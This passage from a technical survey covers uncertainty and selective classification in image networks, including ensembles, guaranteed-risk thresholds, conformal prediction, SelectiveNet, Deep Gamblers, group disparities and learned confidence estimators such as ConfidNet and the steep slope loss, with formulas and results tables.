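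Ensembles did best overall on the photographs and had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. One possible reason is that ten networks have more capacity than one. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network, but neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium and high severity. The test gives no sign that capacity is the cause, but it does not rule it out, because a doubling is much less than a tenfold increase.

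The more likely reason is that the networks' predictions differ on blurred images. Training leads networks with different starting weights to make similar predictions on images like those they trained on, but not on blurred ones. When their predictions differ, the average score falls. The experiments on text support this explanation. Of all the methods, only ensembles consistently spread their probability more widely over the classes when the newsgroup messages came from unfamiliar topics. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although the gains continued slowly up to fifty.

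Ensembles reduce the problem without solving it. Their ECE was above 11% in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, and Ovadia and colleagues found that every method got worse as the shift increased. On the MNIST digits, the most robust method was instead stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet and performed very poorly on the advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that how methods rank on MNIST is weak evidence of how they rank on other datasets.

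The invented two-class network shows where the error in temperature scaling comes from. On clean images its logits were 4 and 0, it was right 80% of the time, and the fitted temperature of 2.89 brought its score to 0.80. Suppose that blur lowers its accuracy to 60% but its larger logit only to 3. The score becomes 0.74, which is 14 points too high. The right temperature for the blurred images would be 7.4, but finding it takes labelled blurred images. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) later extended the fit to labelled images from several sources. A developer with only clean images cannot tell from them how large the temperature should be after conditions change.

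## Rules and networks for abstaining, 2017 to 2023

A developer who uses labelled held-out images, instead of Chow's rule, to set the threshold for abstaining has to allow for chance. The error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate, and a developer who tries many thresholds will tend to choose one for which the sample understates the error.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this luck. The user supplies a trained classifier, any confidence score, $m$ labelled images from outside the training set, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

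1. Sort the labelled images by confidence score.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the $n$ images it accepts and the $j$ errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the real error rate for accepted images.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2, halving the remaining range each time, for $L = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds in all. Return the last threshold and its bound.

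The bound in step 3 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i} b^i (1-b)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{L}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $j$ errors or fewer among $n$ images if the real error rate were $b$. At the solution, this probability equals $\delta/L$. Dividing $\delta$ by $L$ accounts for the number of thresholds tried, because the chance that at least one of $L$ bounds fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing. Halving the range each round keeps $L$ small, so 25,000 images need only 15 rounds.

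Take an invented case with 1,000 labelled images, a target of 2% and $\delta = 0.05$. There are ten rounds, so each bound may fail with probability 0.005. The first three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Images accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% | lower it |
| 2 | 750 | 9 | 1.2% | 2.6% | raise it |
| 3 | 625 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.7% | lower it |

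The remaining rounds search between 625 and 750 accepted images. In round 2 the observed error rate was 1.2%, well under the 2% target, but nine errors in 750 images are too little evidence that the real rate is below the target. With ten times as many accepted images and the same error rate, the bound would be about 1.6% and the threshold would pass. Even with no errors, at least 263 accepted images are needed to bring the bound below 2%.

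Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with $\delta = 0.001$ and the softmax score. They set each threshold using about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 25,000 for ImageNet, then checked it on the same number of other images. Their best-known result is for top-5 classification, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

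| Images | Network | Target error | Test coverage | Test error on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, top 5 | VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet, top 5 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| ImageNet, one answer | ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, one answer | ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

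The ResNet could classify almost 60% of the images with a guaranteed top-5 error of at most 2%. When it had to name a single class, it could classify only about a quarter of them at the same error target. The test error stayed below the bound for all 38 thresholds that Geifman and El-Yaniv report across their datasets and networks.

They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, using the variance of the predicted class's score over repeated passes as a measure of uncertainty. It did as well as the softmax score on the two CIFAR datasets but much worse on ImageNet. At 60% coverage with one answer per image, the ImageNet error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

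### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the real error rate over all accepted images. If many developers each collected their own labelled set and ran the algorithm, at most a share $\delta$ of them would get a threshold whose real error rate exceeds its bound. The guarantee does not limit the error rate for any one class or kind of image, or specify how many images the classifier will answer.

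It also does not require the scores to be calibrated, or even to rank errors well. If the ranking is poor, the classifier has to withhold more answers to reach the target. If the ranking is very poor, the search can end at a threshold whose bound is far from the target, and the guarantee then applies to that bound rather than to the target.

The guarantee requires the labelled images and the later ones to be independent draws from the same source. The binomial formula assumes that every accepted image has the same chance of being an error, and it calculates an upper bound on that chance from the errors already counted. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1.5% of accepted images from an old camera and 6% of accepted images from a new one. The algorithm, run on labelled images from the old camera, may return a bound of 2%, and that bound will stay the same when someone switches to the new camera.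 The classifier may abstain more often on the new images if its scores fall, but the proof does not ensure that they fall enough to keep the error rate within the bound. Restoring the guarantee requires labelled images from the new camera.

### Sets of labels instead of abstention

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a different guarantee from the same kind of data. Where a selective classifier would abstain, it returns a set of several labels. In a common version, the developer computes one minus the probability of the true class for each of $n$ held-out images and takes $q$, the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these numbers. For a new image $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every class with a probability of at least $1-q$. Then

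$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

provided that the new image and the held-out ones are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new image's own value is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the first $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 held-out images and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If that is 0.90, an image with probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}.

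Here, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of images that a selective classifier answers. The guarantee also does not bound selective risk. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images get a set containing every class, and the other 500 get a single label, which is wrong for 100 of them. The sets contain the true label 90% of the time, yet 20% of the single labels are wrong. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee too, because images from a new source are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

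### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) started from a classifier that was already trained, and said the hardest open question was how to train a classifier and its rule for abstaining together. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), they proposed a way to do this. They compare the idea to an exam with one question on each of ten topics, where students choose five questions to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. Likewise, a network that will answer for only 80% of images might do better if its training concentrated on those images.

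SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output layers, or heads. The prediction head $f$ gives class probabilities as usual. The selection head $g$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers when this number is high enough. An auxiliary head $h$ also predicts the class, but only during training. For a target coverage $c$, the loss on $m$ training images is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Bigl[\hat r + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2\Bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\bigl(h(x_i), y_i\bigr)$$

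$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i), \qquad \hat r = \frac{\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

where $\ell$ is the log loss for a classifier. The term $\hat r$ is a soft version of selective risk, in which each image counts in proportion to its selection output. Training on this term alone would lower $g$ for every image whose loss is above the weighted average and raise it for the rest, until the network selected only a few very easy images. The squared penalty prevents this by pushing up the average selection output $\hat\phi$ whenever it falls below $c$. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's setting of $\lambda = 32$, a shortfall of 10 percentage points adds 0.32 to the term in square brackets. The auxiliary head gives every image equal weight. Without it, the network would pick its favourite part of the training set before it had learned useful features, and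 would overfit to the wrong images.

The penalty did not control coverage precisely. With a threshold of 0.5 on $g$, networks trained for 70% coverage answered on 77% of CIFAR-10 images, and those trained for 95% answered on 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on held-out images, which need no labels because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. By their formula, 5,000 such images bring the real coverage within 2 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

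SelectiveNet made fewer errors than an ordinary network of the same design at every coverage below 100% on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. On the cats and dogs at 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.35%, against 0.68% for an ordinary network that selected images by softmax score, or about 14 errors against 27 on 4,000 answered images. On house numbers, the methods performed equally at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly better below that.

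A drawback is that each coverage level needs its own training run. To test whether this was necessary, Geifman and El-Yaniv took CIFAR-10 networks trained for one coverage and reset their thresholds for another. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, no worse than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, its error rate was 0.51%, against 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. Retraining for a new coverage therefore helped little unless it was far from the original one, which casts some doubt on the exam analogy.

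### Deep Gamblers

A single training run serves every coverage in the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*. They treat classification as a horse race with $m$ horses, one per class. The gambler divides a stake among the horses and may hold some of it back. A bet on the winner pays $o$ times the amount bet, and the money held back keeps its value. In a network, the bets are the softmax outputs for the $m$ classes, and an extra output $p_{m+1}$ is the reserve. Training minimises

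$$-\log\bigl(o\,p_y + p_{m+1}\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the true class. After training, the classifier abstains when the reserve exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets on held-out images for the desired coverage.

The payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and $m$. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so it is best to hold everything back. Above $m$, spreading the stake evenly over all the horses guarantees a profit, so there is no reason to hold anything back. Between these limits, a lower payoff makes the network hold back more of its stake.

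With two classes, it is easy to work out what a perfectly trained network would do. If the likelier class has probability $p$, the network should bet only when $p > 1/o$, and then hold back

$$p_{m+1} = \frac{o\,(1-p)}{o-1}$$

At a payoff of 1.6, a class probability of 0.9 leads to a reserve of 0.27, and a probability of 0.7 leads to a reserve of 0.80. Below 0.625, the reserve is 1. In this ideal case, the reserve ranks the images as $p$ does, except that all images below 0.625 tie, so the ranking does not require an extra output. Liu and colleagues also note that the best reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without any training. They argue that their loss is valuable for the features the network learns from it.

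"Deep Gamblers" compared its method on CIFAR-10 with the results Geifman and El-Yaniv had published for the same type of network, using error rates on the images each model answered.

| Coverage | Softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

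Deep Gamblers made fewer errors even when it answered every image, so its underlying classifier was better. Liu and colleagues had tried 40 values of the payoff and chosen the network with the best accuracy on held-out images, which would favour Deep Gamblers at full coverage. They acknowledge the difference but point out that the relative advantage grows as coverage falls from 100% to 80%. The advantage is gone at 70% coverage, where SelectiveNet made about 22 errors on 7,000 answered images and the other two methods made about 30 each, though these counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

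Low payoffs also made training unreliable. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from the start with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on every image. Liu and colleagues therefore had to train these networks with the ordinary log loss for the first 100 passes through the data before switching to the new loss. Their best network used a payoff of 2.2, so it needed this initial training.

### Where the gain came from

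In both comparisons, the ordinary network differed from SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers in its training and in its rule for selecting which images to answer. In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences. They took networks trained by the newer methods, ignored the selection head or extra output, and selected images by the network's largest class probability instead. This changed only the order in which the network abstained on images, and left its features and class probabilities the same.

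Feng and colleagues found that selecting by the class probabilities gave significantly lower error rates than selecting by the learned selection outputs, at every coverage on every dataset they tried, with no added computation. They concluded that the newer methods did better because their training losses produced better classifiers, and that the learned selection outputs made the results worse. They then added a term to the loss that favours class probabilities concentrated on few classes, which lowered the errors further.

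A learned output has little room to improve on the class probabilities. If the softmax score were the real probability of being right, replacing any accepted image with a rejected one would mean accepting an image less likely to be classified correctly, so no other selection of the same size could make fewer errors on average. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. It treats the softmax score as an approximation to a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if the answer is right with how probable it is if the answer is wrong. Under the conditions of its theorem, selecting by the softmax score is optimal.

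Real softmax scores can fall well short of this ideal. *On selective classification under distribution shift* tested 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and found that many had confidence scores that were poor guides to which images to accept. Dividing each image's logits by their overall size and using the largest result as the score fixed the problem. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* found that softmax-based scores, including those that Feng and colleagues recommended, are sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposed scores based on gaps between the raw logits. Both methods compute the score from the classifier's own outputs, without a trained selection head.

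*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) is the most recent challenge to Feng and colleagues. It uses the softmax score during training to guide the selection head. On CIFAR-100, it reproduced their finding that the softmax score selects better than a learned output. On ImageNet, its selection head did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers networks that used the softmax score for selection. But the networks were trained differently, so the comparison again mixes the quality of the classifier with the quality of the selection.

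### Gaps between groups

All of these methods aim to lower the average error rate on answered images. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that abstaining can lower this average while raising the error rate for some groups. They used three image datasets and two text datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients. Jones and colleagues grouped the cases in each dataset by the combination of true label and clue. They trained ordinary networks, had them abstain when the softmax score was low, and measured accuracy on the answered cases in each group.

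Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage did much less well:

- When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading clue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network answered fewer images.
- On the X-rays, on photographs of land birds and water birds, and on online comments, it rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.
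- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only half the cases, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Results were similar when they used Monte Carlo dropout for the confidence score.

Jones and colleagues explain this through the distribution of what they call the margin, which is the confidence for a correct answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one. For two classes, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the softmax score, so a confidence of 0 means a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 1 means a score of 0.88. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The accuracy on what remains is

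$$A(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(M \ge \tau)}{\mathbb{P}(M \ge \tau) + \mathbb{P}(M \le -\tau)}$$

where $M$ is the margin of a random case. If most of a group's margins are positive, a higher threshold removes a larger share of its errors than of its correct answers. If the network is confidently wrong about most of the group, the opposite happens.

In an invented example, the margins of 90% of the images follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The margins of the other 10% have the same standard deviation but a mean of $-0.25$.

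| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at $\tau = 1$ | Share answered at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All images | 80% | 91% | 50% |

A developer who saw only the bottom row would think abstention works well. A guarantee on the average error rate would not reveal the problem either, because the small group makes up only 7% of the answered images.

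Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution, accuracy always rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and always falls if it starts lower. The proof does not cover the worst groups in the bird and X-ray datasets, where a long tail of confident errors skewed the margin distributions. Accuracy in these groups started above 50%, rose at first and then fell as the threshold increased.

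Gaps between groups can also widen when every group improves. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but chose which answers to withhold at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. The team also proved that a classifier must do worse than its hypothetical counterpart on that group at every threshold when the groups' margins have the same bell-like shape and differ only in their average, as they roughly do for the X-rays.

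Their partial remedy is to train the network with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy and margins more alike across groups. With these networks, abstaining improved the worst group's accuracy at a rate close to that of the imaginary classifier, although small gaps remained on the birds and X-rays. The method needs to know which group each training image belongs to, and developers often lack that information.

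## Training a second network to judge the first, 2018 to 2021

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers change how the classifier is trained, and a developer who has already tested a classifier may not want to retrain it. From 2018, several groups left the classifier unchanged and built a separate method to score its answers. The classifier makes the same mistakes whichever method scores its answers, so any difference in AUROC or AURC comes from the scores alone. These methods therefore avoid Jaeger and colleagues' objection to ranking measures, which was that a method can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot.

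### Distances to training images

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, pointed out that calibrating a score does not make its ranking reliable. They suggested that a classifier "may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness". Their alternative, Trust Score, checks each answer against nearby training examples:

1. For each class, drop the training examples that lie in sparse areas, far from others of the same class.
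2. Measure the distance from the new image to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the second distance by the first.

If the nearest example of the predicted class is 5 units away and the nearest example of another class is 2 units away, the Trust Score is 0.4. A score below 1 means that another class is closer, which suggests the prediction may be wrong. The distances can be between raw images or between the outputs of one of the network's layers, and later layers generally worked better.

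Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the classes are reasonably well separated, an answer with a high Trust Score probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The answer can still be wrong, because even that classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. In their experiments, Trust Score picked out correct answers better than the trained classifier's own score when each example had few or a moderate number of features. It did less well with many features, which images usually have. The method also has to store features for the whole training set, which for ImageNet means 1.2 million rows of 768 or 2,048 numbers.

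### The probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues replaced the distances with ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate confidence in the first network's predictions. They first chose what number it should learn to output.

The softmax score has a drawback as a target for the second network: it is always the largest class probability, so a wrong answer can score as high as a right one. "Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence" (2019) instead uses the true class probability (TCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a right answer, TCP equals the softmax score. For a wrong answer, TCP is lower and can be no more than one minus the softmax score. If a classifier calls a dog a cat with a score of 0.95, for example, the TCP is at most 0.05.

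With $K$ classes, TCP comes with two guarantees:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability than the true class.
- If TCP is below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong. The $K$ probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$, and the true class cannot be the largest.

Between these limits, the TCPs of right and wrong answers can overlap. Suppose a classifier gives four classes the probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second class is the true one. The answer is wrong and its TCP is 0.40. On another image the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the first class is the true one. This answer is right, but its TCP is 0.30. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10, possibly because overconfident networks seldom spread their probability so evenly.

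Dividing TCP by the softmax score removes the overlap, because every right answer then gets exactly 1 and every wrong one gets less. As a training target, this ratio did slightly worse than plain TCP on CIFAR-10, with an AUPR-Error of 48.8% against 49.9%. It did slightly better on street scenes, where the network classified every pixel separately and errors were common.

TCP separates right from wrong so well because it uses the correct label, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. The confidence estimator has to guess TCP from the image. With squared error as the loss, the best possible guess is the average TCP over all the labels that the image might have:

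$$\hat c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid x)\; p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$ and $\mathbb{P}(Y=k \mid x)$ is the real one. Take two kinds of image that a two-class network always labels "cat" with a score of 0.9. It is right on 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second. The best guess is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ for the first kind and 0.58 for the second, so a confidence estimator could separate images that the softmax score ties. But if the network's probabilities were all accurate, the sum would become $\sum_k p_k^2$, which with two classes ranks images exactly as the softmax score does. A confidence estimator therefore has something to add only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong in ways that it can detect from the image.

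### How ConfidNet trains

ConfidNet takes its input from the classifier's penultimate layer, so it starts from features that the classifier has already learned. Five fully connected layers follow, and a sigmoid function at the end squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this output $\hat c(x_i)$ and the TCP of each image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat c(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

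Corbière and colleagues first freeze the classifier's weights and train only the new layers. They then copy the classifier's feature layers and train the copy together with the new layers. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so accuracy does not change. In this second stage, they lower the learning rate and turn off dropout to keep the copy close to the original.

How much each stage adds depends on the images. On a small MNIST network, the first stage raised AUPR-Error from the softmax score's 35.1% to 43.9%, and the second raised it to 45.9%. On CIFAR-100, the first stage raised it from 72.0% to 72.7%, and the second to 73.7%. The second stage roughly doubles the computation for each image, because the copied layers must run as well.

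A more direct approach is to train the second network to tell right answers from wrong ones. Corbière and colleagues tried this with the log loss and got an AUPR-Error of 47.9% on CIFAR-10, two points below the result with TCP. A loss that compares pairs of images and rewards the correct order did worse, at 44.0%. They explain these results by saying that TCP carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Two right answers with TCPs of 0.99 and 0.55 would get the same label, although the second came much closer to being an error.

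### Results on small images

The 2019 tests used a single trained classifier for each dataset. A longer version by Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the comparison over five runs. The table gives the averages.

| Images and network | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, Trust Score | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR-Error, softmax score | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet |
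|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 36.1% | 45.5% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 92.9% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 46.2% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 92.1% | 48.4% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 71.3% | 73.6% |

ConfidNet beat the softmax score on all five, but the gains in AUROC were small. On SVHN the gain was 0.2 points, hardly more than the variation between runs. The gains in AUPR-Error were larger, especially on the digits, where errors are so rare that moving a few of them to the bottom of the ranking changes the score a lot. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers also kept 45% of the errors, compared with 49% for the softmax score. Trust Score was competitive only on the simplest network.

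The results table from Corbière and colleagues has exceptions to their claim that ConfidNet is the best method in every setting. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout did better, with an AURC of 0.101 against 0.108 for ConfidNet. Most of that difference is due to accuracy, because averaging over random passes also reduced mistakes. After Corbière and colleagues subtracted the minimum AURC for each error rate, the figures were 0.046 and 0.047. Dropout therefore ranked predictions by confidence about as well as ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 without a second network, although it has to run the first one many times.

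### Too few errors to learn from

A confidence estimator needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from, but an accurate classifier makes few mistakes. One that is right on 99% of 50,000 training images misclassifies only 500. Suppose the true class probability (TCP) is 0.98 for each correctly classified image and 0.05 for each misclassified one. An estimator that ignored the image and always output 0.97 would have an average squared error of just 0.009. Its squared error would be 0.85 on each misclassified image, but these images are too rare to raise the average much.

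Corbière and colleagues also tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the training images, since a classifier gets more images wrong when it has not trained on them. AUPR-Error fell from 59.7% to 38.2% on the simpler MNIST network, from 45.5% to 31.9% on the other MNIST network, and from 48.6% to 43.2% on SVHN, in all three cases worse than the plain softmax score. The held-out MNIST images supplied few errors to learn from, because a classifier that is right on at least 97% of 6,000 digits gets at most 180 wrong.

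The held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, and by just 0.3 points. The classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. At those rates, it made about 2,000 errors on the 45,000 training images and almost as many, about 1,700, on the 5,000 held-out images. Holding out more images would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier. Corbière and colleagues name the shortage of errors as a limitation of their method and suggest creating more of them artificially, for example by heavily altering the training images.

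Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, changed ConfidNet's loss, arguing that it biases the scores towards correct examples because it treats them and errors alike. His version adds a penalty when an error scores above a threshold near $1/K$ or a correct answer scores below a slightly higher threshold. The loss can also give errors more weight, but he left that weight at 1, which has no effect, in all his experiments. He combined the new loss with a different type of classifier, so part of any improvement may come from that. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the combination had an AUROC of 87.0%, compared with 87.1% for ConfidNet on an ordinary classifier and 84.9% for that classifier's softmax score.

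*Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty* (Li, Zheng and Zhang, 2021) introduces balanced TCP, which keeps the squared error but gives less weight to images whose TCP is close to that of many others. This reduces the influence of the many correct answers with a TCP near 1. The last stage of the method also trains the classifier, which changes the mistakes it makes, so balanced TCP and ConfidNet are no longer tested on the same mistakes. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.1% on CIFAR-10, against 85.6% for ConfidNet in their own tests. Both figures are below the 91.5% that Corbière and colleagues had measured for the plain softmax score on their CIFAR-10 network.

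### The steep slope loss

The largest test of a confidence estimator in this period was on ImageNet. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) used a Vision Transformer as the classifier, which cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to the others. The classifier was right on 83.9% of the 50,000 test images. The confidence estimator was a second Vision Transformer that started from the classifier's weights and was trained for one pass through the 1.2 million training images.

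They found that the usual losses produced estimators that accepted almost everything. Their new loss drops TCP and goes back to labels of right and wrong. The estimator outputs a number $z$, which should be positive for a correct answer and negative for an error. The loss is

$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha^{+} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{+}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\[4pt] e^{\,\alpha^{-} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{-}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

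In the paper's printed formula, $z$ has the opposite sign in both exponents, which would push correct and incorrect answers in the wrong directions. The version here follows the paper's description of what the loss does.

The fraction $z/(1+|z|)$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, so the loss has an upper limit, unlike the log loss. The two constants $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ set how steep each curve is. With the Vision Transformer, Luo and colleagues used $\alpha^{+} = 1$ and $\alpha^{-} = 3$. The loss for rejecting a correct answer is then at most $e - e^{-1} = 2.35$, while the loss for accepting an error can be as high as $e^3 - e^{-3} = 20.0$. One confidently accepted error can add more to the total loss than eight confidently rejected correct answers, which partly makes up for the scarcity of errors.

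The table gives averages over three runs. Log loss appears in the paper as cross-entropy, and focal loss is a variant that gives less weight to easy examples. The last two columns use a fixed threshold for each method.

| Loss for the confidence estimator | AUROC | FPR-95 | Correct answers accepted | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 51.62% | 93.0% | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| Focal loss | 52.38% | 93.4% | 99.15% | 1.35% |
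| TCP | 60.14% | 88.4% | 99.73% | 0.00% |
| Steep slope | 73.68% | 80.5% | 87.52% | 38.27% |

With the log loss, the second network was barely better than chance. TCP helped somewhat, and the steep slope loss helped much more. The last column is unfair to TCP, because Luo and colleagues counted an answer as rejected only if its score was below $1/K$ (0.001 with 1,000 classes), while the threshold for the other losses was 0.5. AUROC does not depend on these thresholds, and on that measure the steep slope loss leads by 13.5 points.

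Giving more weight to errors in the log loss did not have the same effect. When errors counted 5 times as much as correct answers, the estimator still rejected only 3% of them. When they counted 20 times as much, it rejected 99.5% of the errors but also 99.7% of the correct answers. AUROC stayed between 50.8% and 52.1%, so the extra weight moved the scores up or down without improving their order. With log loss and a more elaborate weighting scheme from research on rare classes, AUROC reached 65.6%.

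Some of the steep slope loss's lead may come from how the networks were trained. Luo and colleagues chose a learning rate that suited the log loss and focal loss, then used it for all four losses. They also report that the steep slope loss produced gradients, the signals used to update the weights, about twice as large as those of the log loss and almost four times as large as those of TCP. Larger gradients could have trained the estimator further in the single pass it made through the data. A longer run or a separate learning rate for each loss would have tested this.

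The steep slope loss also gave the highest AUROC on altered images. On ImageNet photographs with the strongest defocus blur, the classifier's accuracy fell to 31.8%. AUROC was 64.3% for the steep slope loss, 54.3% for TCP and 50.1% for the log loss. At the fixed threshold, the steep slope estimator still accepted 63% of the classifier's errors. It had been trained only on ordinary photographs. In 2022, Qu and colleagues tried to overcome this restriction by training on changing conditions.

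The main ImageNet table compares the four confidence estimators with one another but omits the plain softmax score, so it does not show whether any of them was worth training. Later re-tests supplied softmax results on ImageNet. Luo and colleagues did include the softmax score in their tests on small images, where the differences were slight. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 91.5% for the softmax score, 92.1% for TCP and 92.2% for the steep slope loss. On MNIST, all three were between 98.6% and 98.9%.

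### An AUPR-Error below chance

One result in the ImageNet table also does not fit the rest: the steep slope loss has the best AUROC of the four but the lowest AUPR-Error, at 10.26%. That is well below chance, since the classifier is wrong on 16.1% of the images and a random ranking would therefore have an AUPR-Error of about 16.1%.

Luo and colleagues noticed the low value and attributed it to the other methods accepting nearly every answer, which they say leads to a high AUPR-Error. But AUPR-Error depends only on the order of the scores, so accepting more answers at a fixed threshold does not by itself raise it.

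The mismatch can be put in numbers. The following arithmetic is not in the paper and needs only the definitions of the two measures. Sort the $n$ errors from the lowest score to the highest, and let $c_i$ be the number of correct answers that score below the $i$-th error. At that point in the ranking, precision is $i/(i+c_i)$, and AUPR-Error is the average of these values. AUROC fixes the average of the $c_i$: divided by $n$, it equals $r(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$, where $r$ is the ratio of correct answers to errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for a large test set without ties,

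$$\text{AUPR-Error} \;\ge\; \frac{\bigl(\int_0^1 \sqrt{x}\,dx\bigr)^2}{r(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac12} = \frac{4/9}{r(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac12}$$

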